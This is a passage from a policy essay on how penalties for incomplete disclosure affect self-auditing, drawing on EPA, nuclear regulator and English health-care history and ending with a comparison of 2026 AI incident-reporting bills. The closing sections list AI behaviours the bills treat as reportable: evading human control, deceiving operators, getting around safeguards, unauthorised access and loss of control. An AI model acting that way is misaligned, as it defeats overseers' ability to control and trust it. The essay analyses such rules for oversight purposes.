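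An audit would be even less attractive for rarer violations, or if it raised the chance of detection, as monitoring does in Arlen and Kraakman's example. Stafford's model leaves out that risk, but Pfaff and Sanchirico focus on it in an earlier model, published in 2000. They propose reducing a company's fine to the extent that the regulator relied on the company's own audit to detect the violation. For example, if an audit raises the chance of detection from 20% to 50%, cutting a $1 million fine to $400,000 for a company that audits keeps the expected fine at $200,000 with or without the audit.

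Under that proposal, the company wouldn't have to disclose anything to get the lower fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico argue that a company might well count as a regulatory success if it audits itself, repairs what it finds and says nothing. Their argument is more convincing for a leaking valve than for a flaw in an AI model, because other developers' models may have the same flaw.

### Mostly paperwork

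By October 1999, about 670 organizations had used the Audit Policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA cited these totals as a sign of success. To find out what the violations were, Pfaff and Sanchirico obtained paper files on 137 cases from 1994 to 1999, involving about 3,400 violations, and classified each violation by type. They compared these with roughly 21,000 violations from the EPA's ordinary enforcement over the same years. They measured seriousness by the fine the EPA proposed before any discount.

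| | Share involving reporting or record-keeping | Average proposed fine per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed under the Audit Policy | 92% | $5,674 |
| Ordinary administrative cases | 18% | $17,800 |
| Ordinary court cases | 4% | $527,236 |

More than half the disclosed violations were failures to notify authorities about hazardous materials under a single section of a law. Ordinary administrative cases rarely involve that section. The telephone company GTE, for instance, disclosed that it had not told local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites. Unauthorized discharges into water, the most common violation in ordinary administrative cases, were rarely disclosed.

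Of the 137 cases, 35 accounted for almost nine tenths of the violations, and GTE's was one of the biggest. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, two categories of reporting failure still made up more than 70% of the total, so the pattern isn't just a result of how the EPA counts batteries.

The policy's own conditions explain some of this. The EPA refuses the discount for violations that may cause serious harm, which excludes many of the worst ones. The way it calculates the discount probably matters too. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that, because a disclosing company still pays back what it gained, disclosure is worthwhile only if the gravity component's share of the fine exceeds the company's chance of going undetected. GTE's gravity component was $2.38 million and its economic gain only $52,264, so 98% of the fine was punishment. Disclosure made sense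 for GTE if it thought the EPA had more than about a 2% chance of finding the batteries. A company that had saved $1 million by not installing pollution controls, and faced a gravity component of $1 million, would need to think its chance of getting caught was above 50%.

The same arithmetic would apply to AI. A discount that waives only the punitive part of a penalty should work well for a late form but badly for a hazard that the developer saved a lot of money by not fixing.

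Pfaff and Sanchirico consider several other explanations but can't test them. Paperwork violations may be cheaper to find than leaks. Companies may worry that disclosing an emission will lead to a private lawsuit, which the EPA can't waive. A few may report minor violations to distract the agency from major ones. Companies may also have found many serious violations and fixed them without reporting them, in which case the Audit Policy could have encouraged much more searching than the disclosures suggest.

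The data can't rule that out, because nobody knows how many companies audited. Stafford wanted to study auditing directly but found no comprehensive records, since companies don't have to tell the EPA that they have auditing programs. Records of the disclosures are also incomplete. One EPA regional office listed 31 self-disclosure cases on its website, but only seven of them were in the agency's national file.

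### Confessing after an inspection

If the threat of inspection makes auditing worthwhile, as in Stafford's model, companies that have recently dealt with an inspector should disclose more. In *Coerced Confessions*, a study of who used the Audit Policy, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken some kind of enforcement action against them. Facilities were also more likely to disclose if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported, so both the threat of enforcement and the immunity seem to have mattered.

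This creates a problem for a regulator that hopes to save money by letting companies police themselves. Stafford followed about 9,500 facilities that produced or managed large amounts of hazardous waste from 1992 to 2001. By 2001, half of the states had an audit or self-disclosure policy. Facilities in states with a self-disclosure policy were less likely to be inspected in a given year, after allowing for differences in their size, activities and history. Stafford suggests that states may have substituted these policies for inspections. In the example above, cutting the chance of inspection from 20% to 15% is enough to stop the factory from auditing, even though the discount hasn't changed.

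Stafford's model also allows for a better outcome, in which most facilities audit and disclose, and regulators can move their inspectors to the ones that don't, where they are more likely to find violations. This works only if regulators can tell which companies are really searching, and disclosure is an imperfect sign of that. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators did shift their attention away from companies that disclosed violations, and that companies that disclosed and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. This suggests that the regulators' trust was mostly justified.

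A less encouraging study, *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011), found no significant long-term effect of auditing on Michigan manufacturing plants' compliance with hazardous-waste rules. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a company that reports its own violations and promises to keep checking may be unusually determined to improve, while a plant that carries out one audit may not be. But together they make it harder to assume that more auditing means fewer violations.

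The evidence on inspections is the most useful part of this research for an AI regulator, because a developer's private logs are harder for an inspector to find by chance than a leaking drum.

### The overdue chemical studies of 1991

Four years before the Audit Policy, the EPA tried a simpler program with a group of companies that had complained about its penalties. The program concerned a candor rule, which is more like AI laws than rules about leaks and filters are.

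Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, passed in 1976, requires companies that make, process or distribute chemicals to tell the EPA immediately when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The information doesn't have to prove the risk. Civil penalties apply even if the company broke the rule unknowingly. Of the rules described so far, this one is closest to the broad, no-fault candor penalty that should most discourage companies from looking for risks.

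The rule also defines knowledge broadly. *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), written for lawyers, explains that a company has obtained information as soon as any employee capable of appreciating its significance has it. The EPA then expects a report within 15 working days. Information that a reasonably prudent person would be expected to have also counts. If a toxicologist finds a memo about severe health effects while clearing out old files, the company may have to report it, even if the memo is older than the law. For a company with decades of studies in storage, reviewing them was legally risky in much the same way as reading old logs is for an AI developer.

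By 1990, some companies were openly saying that the EPA's "very high monetary penalties" discouraged them from auditing past studies and reporting them. They also alleged that the agency had changed its interpretation of the rule, exposing them to penalties for studies they had thought they could keep to themselves. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) records both complaints. The agency denied changing its interpretation. It thought some companies were wrongly discounting serious results, such as tumors in laboratory animals, in light of other evidence instead of reporting them. But it wanted the studies, so it offered companies a one-time deal.

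A company that joined the Compliance Audit Program agreed to search its files and submit everything reportable. It paid $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to a total of $1 million. In return, the EPA waived any further civil penalty for reporting those studies late.

The cap mattered most to the companies with the most overdue studies. A company with 100 overdue animal studies paid $600,000. At 167 studies it reached the cap and paid nothing more for any others. A company with 1,000 overdue studies therefore paid an average of only $1,000 for each. Once a company expected to reach the cap, the EPA's penalties gave it no financial reason to stop looking for more studies. Lawsuits by people exposed to the chemicals still might, because the agreement did not protect companies from them.

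The EPA kept some threats in place. It warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that stayed out. A company that took part but decided a study wasn't reportable could still face the ordinary penalties if the EPA later disagreed. A senior official had to certify that the company's final report was true, accurate and complete. Each submission also counted as a prior violation if the company broke the same rule again.

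Companies originally had until October 1991 to finish. In April, EPA (1991) announced extensions for companies with a large volume of records, but the agency looked unfavorably on requests from those that hadn't yet submitted anything. This discouraged companies from holding everything back until the last day. The part of the program covering toxicity studies closed on 30 October 1992.

About 125 companies took part, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act*, and they submitted thousands of studies. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* puts the total reports under this rule since 1977 at just over 20,000. A large part of what the government has learned through the rule therefore seems to have come in less than two years, from companies that had been breaking it.

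Critics of harsh penalties can reasonably regard this as their best case. Companies said heavy penalties kept them from searching their files. The EPA replaced those penalties with modest, predictable ones, and the companies then searched and reported. Uncertainty about the penalties may have mattered as much as the amount. The EPA designed the program so that companies could work out their liability before deciding whether to join, which they couldn't do under the ordinary penalty policy.

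Defenders can argue from the same history that the high penalties failed to produce reports because they were mostly theoretical. The rule had been in force for about 14 years, and on this view companies could only have built up thousands of unreported studies if they had little fear of getting caught. GAO (1984), the congressional auditor, found that the EPA gave its program for chemicals already on the market low priority and that the program's funding had dropped by a third since 1981. That finding isn't specifically about enforcing the reporting rule, but an agency with a shrinking program was unlikely to search company files.

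The timing suggests that both sides are partly right. Companies complained about the penalties after the EPA had begun bringing enforcement cases that made the penalties credible, and it is hard to see why a company would otherwise pay up to $1 million to escape them. But a company that discovered 1,000 overdue studies might have faced a ruinous bill for reporting them if the EPA had not capped the total. The EPA raised the expected penalty for staying silent and lowered the penalty for reporting at about the same time, and the record gives no way to separate the two effects.

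A more innocent explanation is that some companies had withheld studies because they honestly thought the rule didn't cover them. The *Practitioner's Guide* attributes the program to a realization that the EPA and the industry had understood differently what was reportable. Honest misreadings of a rule are hard to tell from convenient ones, and the 125 companies probably included both. Confusion may also have inflated the number of studies. A company that was unsure about a study had good reason to submit it, since leaving it out risked the full penalty. Including a study that involved no effects in humans cost at most $6,000, or nothing if the company had already reached the cap.

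The confusion stopped half of the program. The reporting rule also covered chemical spills and the spread of chemicals through the environment, and participants asked so many questions about those categories that the EPA withdrew its guidance and postponed that part of the audit. The agency still hadn't finished the new guidance in 1994. Companies couldn't search their records for reportable events because the EPA hadn't settled which events were reportable. AI developers have a similar difficulty with the EU's definition of a serious incident.

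The program succeeded in getting chemical companies to search studies they already had. They had paid for the studies, and some of their employees had presumably read them, so the search cost little compared with the original research. An AI developer with ten million pages of unread logs is in a similar position, and a capped penalty might well persuade it to read them. It is less clear whether such a cap would lead a developer to begin new red-teaming. After 1992, a chemical company that commissioned a new study still had to report a bad result immediately, and if it had joined the program, it now had prior violations on its record.

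## How nuclear power and British health care punish incomplete disclosure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, used to punish honest omissions under the same category of violation as lies. In 1984 it asked the companies it regulated whether this had made them less open, and in 1987 it changed the rule. England, by contrast, had no statutory duty to tell patients about harmful mistakes until 2014, and in 2025 the government proposed prison sentences for officials who withhold information from inquiries.

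### The fault at North Anna

Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) wanted to build four reactors at North Anna, in rural Virginia, on a site with a geological fault. Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975) reports that a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing board found that the company had made 12 false statements between 1968 and 1973. The board imposed $60,000 in fines, the most severe penalties in its 13-year history. After further proceedings inside the agency, the Commission found seven false statements and set the fines at $32,500.

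In *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the Fourth Circuit upheld a fine against the company even though all parties agreed that it had believed its statements when it made them. The law penalized "any material false statement", and the court accepted the Commission's view that a company could make one without knowing it was false. Silence about an issue of major importance to a license also counted as a false statement. Information was material if a reasonable member of the Commission's staff should consider it in doing his job.

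This penalty was almost purely for a lack of candor, because the agency had ruled in a separate case that the site was stable and that the plant could operate there without undue risk.

The Commission cleared VEPCO of 12 other charges, two of which concerned a consultant's mistaken opinion. The Fourth Circuit noted that the consultant sincerely held this opinion and had based it on investigations that were neither inadequate nor negligent. A company that investigated competently but reached the wrong conclusion was therefore fairly safe under the rule, much as it would be under California's exception for reasonable statements about AI risk. It could still be penalized for leaving out awkward evidence it knew about, even if it honestly thought the evidence unimportant.

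The fine came to less than $5,000 per statement, a small sum for a utility building four reactors. The more serious threat was that the same law let the Commission revoke a license over a material false statement.

### What companies told the NRC about chill

The NRC applied the North Anna standard widely over the next decade, and its notice in the Federal Register (1987) lists some of the cases. One company failed to mention in an informal meeting that it had received draft reports. Another told the NRC that its emergency sirens were working when they were not. Others gave wrong answers about lubricants, or told an inspector that radioactive material had stayed in storage when someone had used it.

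In March 1984 the NRC asked for comments on whether its emphasis on false statements had improved communication or had "a chilling effect". Twenty-nine organizations and individuals replied, including utilities, law firms and an employee at a nuclear facility. Most thought the definition of a "material false statement" was too broad. Many pointed out that the public understands the term to mean a lie, so the NRC was branding companies and their staff as dishonest for innocent mistakes. They also objected to penalties for spoken remarks, because plant staff talk to inspectors every day.

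An outside committee then heard from 46 witnesses and largely agreed with the critics. It concluded in 1985 that applying the label to inadvertent errors would eventually reduce the information reaching the NRC, if it hadn't already. It found growing pressure within companies to limit what people told the NRC orally, and thought the label lowered staff morale. Penalties for omissions worried companies the most. The NRC had cited few omissions, but nobody could tell in advance what a company had to volunteer, and the committee described the resulting sense of vulnerability as widespread.

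This is some of the best direct testimony that a candor rule can discourage communication, though much of it came from people with an interest in softer rules. According to the Commission's summary, the commenters complained about what they could safely say to the NRC, whereas AI critics most fear that developers will investigate less. The summary mentions no utility that inspected its plant less in order to have less to disclose. Utilities had little freedom to do that anyway, since other NRC rules required inspections and quality checks.

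The size of the fines doesn't explain the fear very well either. Committee members argued that the NRC could penalize an outrageous omission just as heavily under another name without weakening deterrence. They wanted to change the stigma and the vagueness more than the maximum penalty.

### The rule the NRC adopted in 1987

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a new rule in December 1987. The version for reactors, *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information*, has two parts.

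The first part requires everything a company gives the NRC, and every record the NRC requires it to keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". This kept most of the North Anna standard. A company can still violate it through an honest mistake or by leaving out something material. But the NRC would now cite the company for inaccurate information and reserve the term "material false statement" for egregious cases.

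The second part covers information that nobody asked for. A company must tell the NRC within two working days if it identifies information with a significant implication for public safety. According to FindLaw's *§ 10.50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information*, the company violates this part only if it withholds information it has itself identified as significant.

*Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987), the Commission secretary's record of the vote, includes a marked-up draft of the agency's answers to its critics. Some companies thought "significant" was too vague and predicted that cautious companies would flood the NRC with information. The Commission replied that companies no longer had to guess what the NRC would consider material, because the test was whether the company itself recognized a safety problem. A few commenters wanted to keep the harsh label for a wide range of errors,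 as an incentive to report fully. The Commission thought the label would work better if used less often, because people might withhold information for fear of it.

One commenter predicted a "compliance nightmare" if the completeness standard applied to internal quality-assurance files. The Commission answered that an incomplete file already broke its rules. An AI regulator that required developers to keep agent logs could likewise treat an incomplete log as a violation, so that developers could not avoid penalties by recording less.

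A weakness of the second part of the rule is that a company has nothing to report if it never recognizes a danger. The Commission said it could look for objective signs that a company had recognized a problem. This helps when a company pretends not to have understood the problem, but not when it never looked for one.

The record shows why the NRC changed the rule but not whether the change worked, because it includes no measure of how freely companies spoke to the agency before and after 1987.

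### How the NRC grades an inaccurate report

The agency's Enforcement Policy describes its general approach to violations, and the latest revision took effect on 27 February 2026 (NRC, 2026). The version prepared for that revision grades violations from Level I, the most serious, to Level IV. For inaccurate or missing information, the grade depends mainly on how careless the company was and on what the NRC would have done if it had known the truth.

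| What the truth would have led the NRC to do | Honest error | Deliberate, or in careless disregard of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Order a shutdown or other immediate action | Level II | Level I |
| Reconsider its position or make a substantial further inquiry | Level III | Level II |
| Something smaller, such as widening the next routine inspection | Level IV | Usually at least Level III |

An honest error can therefore reach the second-highest grade if it hid a serious danger. Careless disregard, which the Commission described in 1987 as reckless or callously indifferent conduct, counts almost as heavily as a lie.

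The NRC considers fines for violations at the top three severity levels. It asks whether the company deserves credit for finding the violation, and whether the company corrected it promptly and thoroughly.

| | Prompt and thorough correction | Inadequate correction |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for finding the violation | No fine | Standard fine |
| No credit | Standard fine | Twice the standard fine |

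A company with no serious violation in the past two years falls under the more lenient first row of the table for an unintentional Level III violation, regardless of who found it. The NRC can set a higher or lower penalty than the table gives. The scheme resembles the one Arlen and Kraakman recommend, except that the NRC can reduce the fine to zero.

The NRC normally gives credit if a company finds a problem before it causes an accident or other event, even if the company missed earlier chances to find it. When an event reveals the problem, the company can still get credit if it was running a test or audit at the time and was, in the policy's phrase, "looking for the problem". When an NRC inspector finds the violation first, the agency asks whether the company should reasonably have found it earlier. The NRC's policy therefore rewards the search itself, unlike the Justice Department's self-disclosure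 policy.

Most Level IV violations don't lead to a formal citation. If a company has a corrective action program that the NRC considers adequate, the agency normally records the violation in an inspection report and doesn't ask for a written reply. To qualify, the company must enter the problem in its program and fix it within a reasonable time, and the violation usually can't be willful. A company without such a program gets this treatment only for violations it found itself. Violations too small for Level IV normally don't appear in inspection reports, although the company still has to correct them.

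Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024. These totals cover violations of every kind by companies and individuals.

The NRC may also waive the fine for an old mistake in a plant's design or construction, even for a violation as serious as Level II, if the company found it through a voluntary search and routine checks would probably have missed it. It may even skip the citation if the problem has little to do with how the company runs the plant today, which normally means that it is at least three years old or dates from construction. The stated purpose is to find subtle defects before an emergency exposes them. An AI regulator could offer the same terms to a developer that searches its archived logs, although it would probably have to count problems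 as old after months rather than years.

The policy also gives companies a chance to correct errors. If a company promptly notices and corrects an error before the NRC relies on the information or questions it, the agency generally takes no action. After that point, it normally takes some action even if the company corrects the error. The NRC doesn't normally cite a company for a statement that was accurate when made but that new evidence later disproves, as long as the company corrects it once the evidence appears. If a company discovers an error and doesn't correct it, the NRC may treat the original mistake more severely.

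### Davis-Besse

The NRC's most serious candor case concerned the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. In 2001 the agency worried about cracks in the metal tubes passing through the lids of reactors like this one, and it wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran the plant, persuaded the agency to wait until February 2002. The inspection found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water.

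The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005. The following January, the company agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects in return for deferred prosecution, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The company admitted the government could prove that employees had knowingly made false representations to keep the plant running past 31 December 2001, according to Good Jobs First's database of corporate penalties. Adjusted for inflation, the settlement was still more than 200 times as large as the North Anna fine.

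Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a contractor. According to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006), the indictment accused them of falsely assuring the NRC that past inspections were good enough for the plant to keep running safely. Juries later convicted the two employees, who received probation, and acquitted the contractor.

The alleged falsehoods were about the quality of the company's inspections. FirstEnergy may not have known about the cavity, but its employees knew that their inspections had been worse than they told the NRC. A regulator that asks how thoroughly a company searched can therefore use a candor rule to punish some deliberate ignorance, without imposing a separate duty to investigate or punishing anyone for an honest finding.

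One of the convicted employees, Andrew Siemaszko, had presented himself as a whistleblower. Whatever the merits of his case, other engineers might conclude that signing a safety report is risky.

### From Stafford Hospital to a duty of candour

England introduced its rules in response to appalling care at Stafford Hospital between 2005 and 2009, where managers gave regulators misleading reassurance. In February 2013 a public inquiry chaired by the barrister Robert Francis recommended a statutory duty to tell patients about serious harm. It also recommended making it a crime for health professionals or directors to deliberately mislead a patient about such an incident, to obstruct someone else's disclosure, or to lie to a regulator.

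Six months later a review led by Don Berwick, an American expert on patient safety, was more cautious. Berwick's group accepted that hospitals should tell patients about serious incidents, but opposed an automatic duty to tell them about every error and near miss, because it thought this would create defensive paperwork and distract staff from care. It wanted criminal sanctions to be extremely rare and aimed mainly at willful or reckless neglect. It also argued that fear damages safety because frightened staff hide their mistakes.

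The resulting law was a compromise. It requires a health care provider to tell the patient or family about an incident that causes at least moderate harm, as soon as reasonably practicable after becoming aware of it. The provider must give a true account of what it knows at the time, apologize, and explain what further inquiries it will make. The law has applied to National Health Service (NHS) bodies since November 2014 and to other registered providers since April 2015. The duty falls on the organization and does not cover near misses. The rule closely resembles a candor rule but is not one, because the provider owes this account to the patient.

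Breaking the duty can be a crime, but the maximum fine per offense is £2,500, and a provider has a defense if it took all reasonable steps to comply. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates English health care, brought its first prosecution under the duty in 2020. University Hospitals Plymouth had not been open with the family of a 91-year-old woman who died after an endoscopy, or apologized to them promptly. The court fined the trust £1,600 and ordered it to pay about £10,900 in costs and charges. In 2023, a court fined Nottingham University Hospitals £800,000 for unsafe maternity care, 500 times the Plymouth fine. A hospital trust deciding whether to investigate a death has much more reason to worry about penalties for the care itself than about penalties for breaking the duty.

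In the Care Act 2014, Parliament created a tougher offense for giving the authorities false information. Certain providers commit a crime if information they are legally required to supply is false or misleading in a material respect, even if they didn't know it. They can escape liability by proving that they took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence. A director who consented to or connived in the offense can go to prison for up to two years. This is close to a no-fault rule with the burden of proof reversed. A provider that made an honest mistake has to show that its checks were good, so it has a reason to check its information.

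The evidence on whether the duty of candor to patients changed behavior is poor. Reports of safety incidents in England rose after 2014, but they had been rising for years before. Inquiries have found that some hospitals kept avoiding scrutiny. Bill Kirkup's 2022 investigation of maternity care in East Kent, which covered 2009 to 2020, described the hospital trust as defensive and not open with families.

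Donna Ockenden's review of maternity care in Shrewsbury and Telford, also from 2022, found that the trust had downgraded some serious incidents to a local form of review, apparently to avoid outside scrutiny. Families lost both disclosure and a proper investigation. This is closer to what critics of strict penalties predict, but it is weak evidence about candor penalties because the trust was avoiding a general system for reporting serious incidents, partly in years before the duty of candour existed. It does show how an organization can be tempted to classify an event as minor before finding out what happened, if only events above a certain threshold must be reported.

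### A safe space for investigators and a bill for officials

England also created a body that investigates health care without assigning blame. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which gained statutory powers in October 2023, can promise witnesses that it generally won't disclose what they tell it. It may still disclose material from this "safe space" to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients, for instance, and the High Court can order disclosure. A witness who knowingly gives investigators false information commits a crime.

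This arrangement combines a strict rule against lying with protection for people who tell the truth. The hospital can't use it to hide the underlying facts from patients, who can still see their medical records and are still owed an honest account. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving the investigators into the CQC. The move could test whether witnesses trust a promise of confidentiality from a body that also prosecutes hospitals. American pilots distrusted a similar arrangement in 1975, which is why their reports go to NASA.

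The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which the government introduced in September 2025, relies much more on punishment. Campaigners call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 football supporters were fatally injured and police gave false accounts of the cause. As introduced, it required public authorities and officials, including those in the NHS, to cooperate candidly with inquiries and inquests. Breaking that duty intentionally or recklessly, or seriously misleading the public, could bring up to two years in prison. In January 2026 the government postponed the bill's next stage in the House of Commons because of a dispute over how the duty should apply to the intelligence services.

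Campaigners for the bereaved families argued that existing duties had failed because no individual faced a penalty for ignoring them. Plymouth's £1,600 fine, paid with public money, supports that argument. Berwick's warning about fear is the obvious objection, but it applies more strongly to honest mistakes, which the bill's offenses exclude. The harder cases would involve recklessness. A junior manager who isn't sure whether an old email matters may ask a lawyer before answering, which could slow an inquiry even if it hid nothing. The duty also applies mainly once an official inquiry is under way, when an organization can no longer choose whether anyone investigates.

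### Which features made the rules tolerable

The NRC's experience is evidence that a no-fault rule can work. The agency can still cite a company for an honest error, but the company usually has a chance to correct it, and a small error rarely brings a penalty. The version people feared in 1984 applied to the same kinds of mistake, but it came with an accusation of dishonesty and a vague duty to volunteer whatever the NRC might later think important.

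Having time to correct a report could matter a great deal to an AI developer. In the earlier example, a developer that gets credit for disclosure will search its logs only if its risk of a $400 million penalty for an honest omission is at most 1.25%. Suppose one in ten of its first reports leaves out something important. If correcting a report in time avoids the penalty, the developer has to catch seven in eight of those omissions to bring the risk down to 1.25%, which it can do only by continuing to read its logs after it has reported. Without a chance to correct its reports, the risk would stay at 10%, and the developer wouldn't search its logs at all.

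Materiality is harder to copy. Asking companies to report what they recognize as significant removed the guesswork for reactor operators, but it also rewards a company for not recognizing things. The NRC accepts a similar gap elsewhere in its policy, where it normally doesn't cite a company for failing to report a condition the company was unaware of. It does cite a company that knew the facts but didn't realize it had to report them.

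The agency can do this because it doesn't depend on what companies choose to notice. Its own inspectors work at every operating reactor, and plants need its permission to run and must test their equipment under its rules. Under a separate rule about defective components, a company also commits a violation if an inadequate review of a possible defect causes it to miss something it should have reported. This oversight also lets the NRC relax some reporting duties. In February 2026, Pham (2026), in *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002*, told inspectors not to cite certain late reports of non-emergencies, until 23 November 2026 or until new rules eliminated the requirements.

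Suppliers that don't hold an NRC license face a looser standard. James Lieberman, the agency's contact for the 1987 proposal, later petitioned it to extend its rules to their mistakes too. RadWaste Monitor quotes his complaint that suppliers who submit reports for NRC approval have only a "moral" obligation to avoid negligent errors, because the law punishes only deliberate ones. AI developers resemble these suppliers more than reactor operators in one respect, since no government inspector sits in their offices reading the logs. If developers had to report only what they recognized as dangerous, the decision to look for dangers would be almost entirely theirs.

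## How AI candor rules could avoid deterring red-teaming and incident review

Most proposals for AI incident reporting would leave developers much of that freedom. They differ more on what a developer must report once it has found something and who may use the report.

Two bills that members of the House introduced in the summer of 2026 would create federal duties. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Representative Moran, would require developers of models that could threaten national security or public safety to report certain behavior and capabilities to the Commerce Department. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Representative Obernolte, combines incident reports with outside audits and would bar states from imposing new obligations on either subject. Both citations are to the bills as introduced.

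GovAI wants state and EU reporting rules to cover more kinds of incident. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues for narrower rules in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), where companies would share failures voluntarily. CircleID describes and criticizes that draft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safe harbor for outside auditors and researchers. The federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA give developers voluntary advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

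| Proposal | What to report | Who receives it | What it leaves out | Protection | Duty to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Evasion of human control, theft of model weights, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | Commerce Department | Some behavior that only a test provoked | Nobody may use the report against the developer, except to enforce the Act | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incidents, including loss of control without injury | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in | Most near misses, and deception in tests designed to elicit it | Confidentiality, but no bar on use as evidence | Safety framework and outside audits for larger developers |
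| GovAI | Incidents and near misses, including those in training and internal use | Regulators | No stated exclusion | Trial safe harbors | Independent investigation of serious events |
| Frontier Model Forum | Narrowly defined incidents | A designated authority | Near misses, which companies would share voluntarily | Sharing would not trigger a duty to report | None |
| SAFE, as CircleID describes it | Mainly security incidents | Participating organizations | Most harms unrelated to security | Confidentiality | None |
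| Brundage and colleagues | Audit findings | The company's board, and sometimes regulators | Developers' own investigators, whom the safe harbor doesn't cover | Safe harbor for auditors and outside researchers | Outside audits |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Incidents and near misses in which an agent acts without instruction | Affected parties, the government and the public | Actions that an operator or attacker directed | None of its own | Recommended monitoring and red-teaming |

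### Where federal reporting stands

The agencies published their guidance in October 2026. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's most detailed advice on securing the environments where developers test models. The guidance is voluntary and includes notifying the government of incidents as one of its ten practices, but the White House task force announced that developers must report incidents immediately.

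Much of the supporting work is unfinished. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 people that May. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) The report lists collecting evidence and sharing incident information among the areas for future work.

In 2022, Congress ordered a separate federal rule that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. The rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). An AI reporting law could face similar delays. The AI Incident Reporting Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which developers the Act covers, and it would cover nobody until the department decides.

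### How the bills treat what red-teaming finds

The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report much more than current state laws do. They would have to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards or gain unauthorized access, even if the attempts hurt nobody.

The Act exempts behavior that arises solely from a test designed to elicit it, if the model isn't in production and the behavior doesn't indicate what the model would do in real use. The last condition makes some sense, because the government needs to know how a model would behave with customers. But it is a problem for red-teaming, because a developer creates more reporting duties for itself by running realistic tests that reveal likely misbehavior than by running artificial ones that provoke implausible misbehavior.

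The exemption doesn't cover dangerous capabilities. If red-teamers discover that a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, the developer has seven days to report it. A developer that never ran the test would have nothing to report, and the Act doesn't require the test. The Act partly makes up for this by giving reports more legal protection than any other proposal does.

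The FRONTIER Act is closer to California's law and has the same four kinds of critical safety incident, but it counts loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would therefore be easier to classify as reportable, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". A dangerous capability is not an incident under this bill, but when a developer releases a model, it must publish the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment it conducted under its safety framework.

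The proposals differ most sharply on near misses. GovAI would make reporting them mandatory. The Frontier Model Forum would keep it voluntary, because it thinks broad reporting duties would bury the important reports and discourage early warnings. Its members would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in keeping reporting voluntary. Still, developers and researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of events in September, which suggests that the volume could be a real problem.

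The AI Incident Reporting Act takes a middle position. Developers must report a near miss if serious harm was reasonably likely and only something unrelated to their own safeguards prevented it. If a model gives a user real help with a dangerous pathogen but the user lacks the skill to grow it, the developer must report the incident. If the developer's filter blocks the answer, this provision doesn't apply. This rewards developers for building safeguards, but it also gives them a reason to credit those safeguards when luck prevented the harm.

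### Telling lies from mistakes

A rule that punishes only knowing concealment spares honest investigators, but the government has to prove what somebody knew. That is hard if a company writes down as little as possible or forbids certain words, as GM did. A rule that punishes every omission avoids this problem but, as in the earlier example, can stop a developer from looking for risks.

The FRONTIER Act applies different standards to different reports by developers. In the reports they publish with new models, it bans only knowingly false statements and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. But the largest developers must also tell the government how they have responded to each outside assessment, and the bill penalizes any "material misrepresentation or omission" in those reports, with no mention of knowledge or good faith. The outside assessor breaks the law only by misleading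 knowingly. Congress could remove the near no-fault penalty for developers by applying the assessor's standard to them.

The AI Incident Reporting Act has no good-faith exemption, but it directs the Commerce Department to consider a company's culpability and good-faith efforts when setting a penalty, which can reach $2 million a day. That should help honest companies after the fact. It is less useful to a lawyer advising a company on whether to open an archive, because the lawyer can't predict how lenient the department will be.

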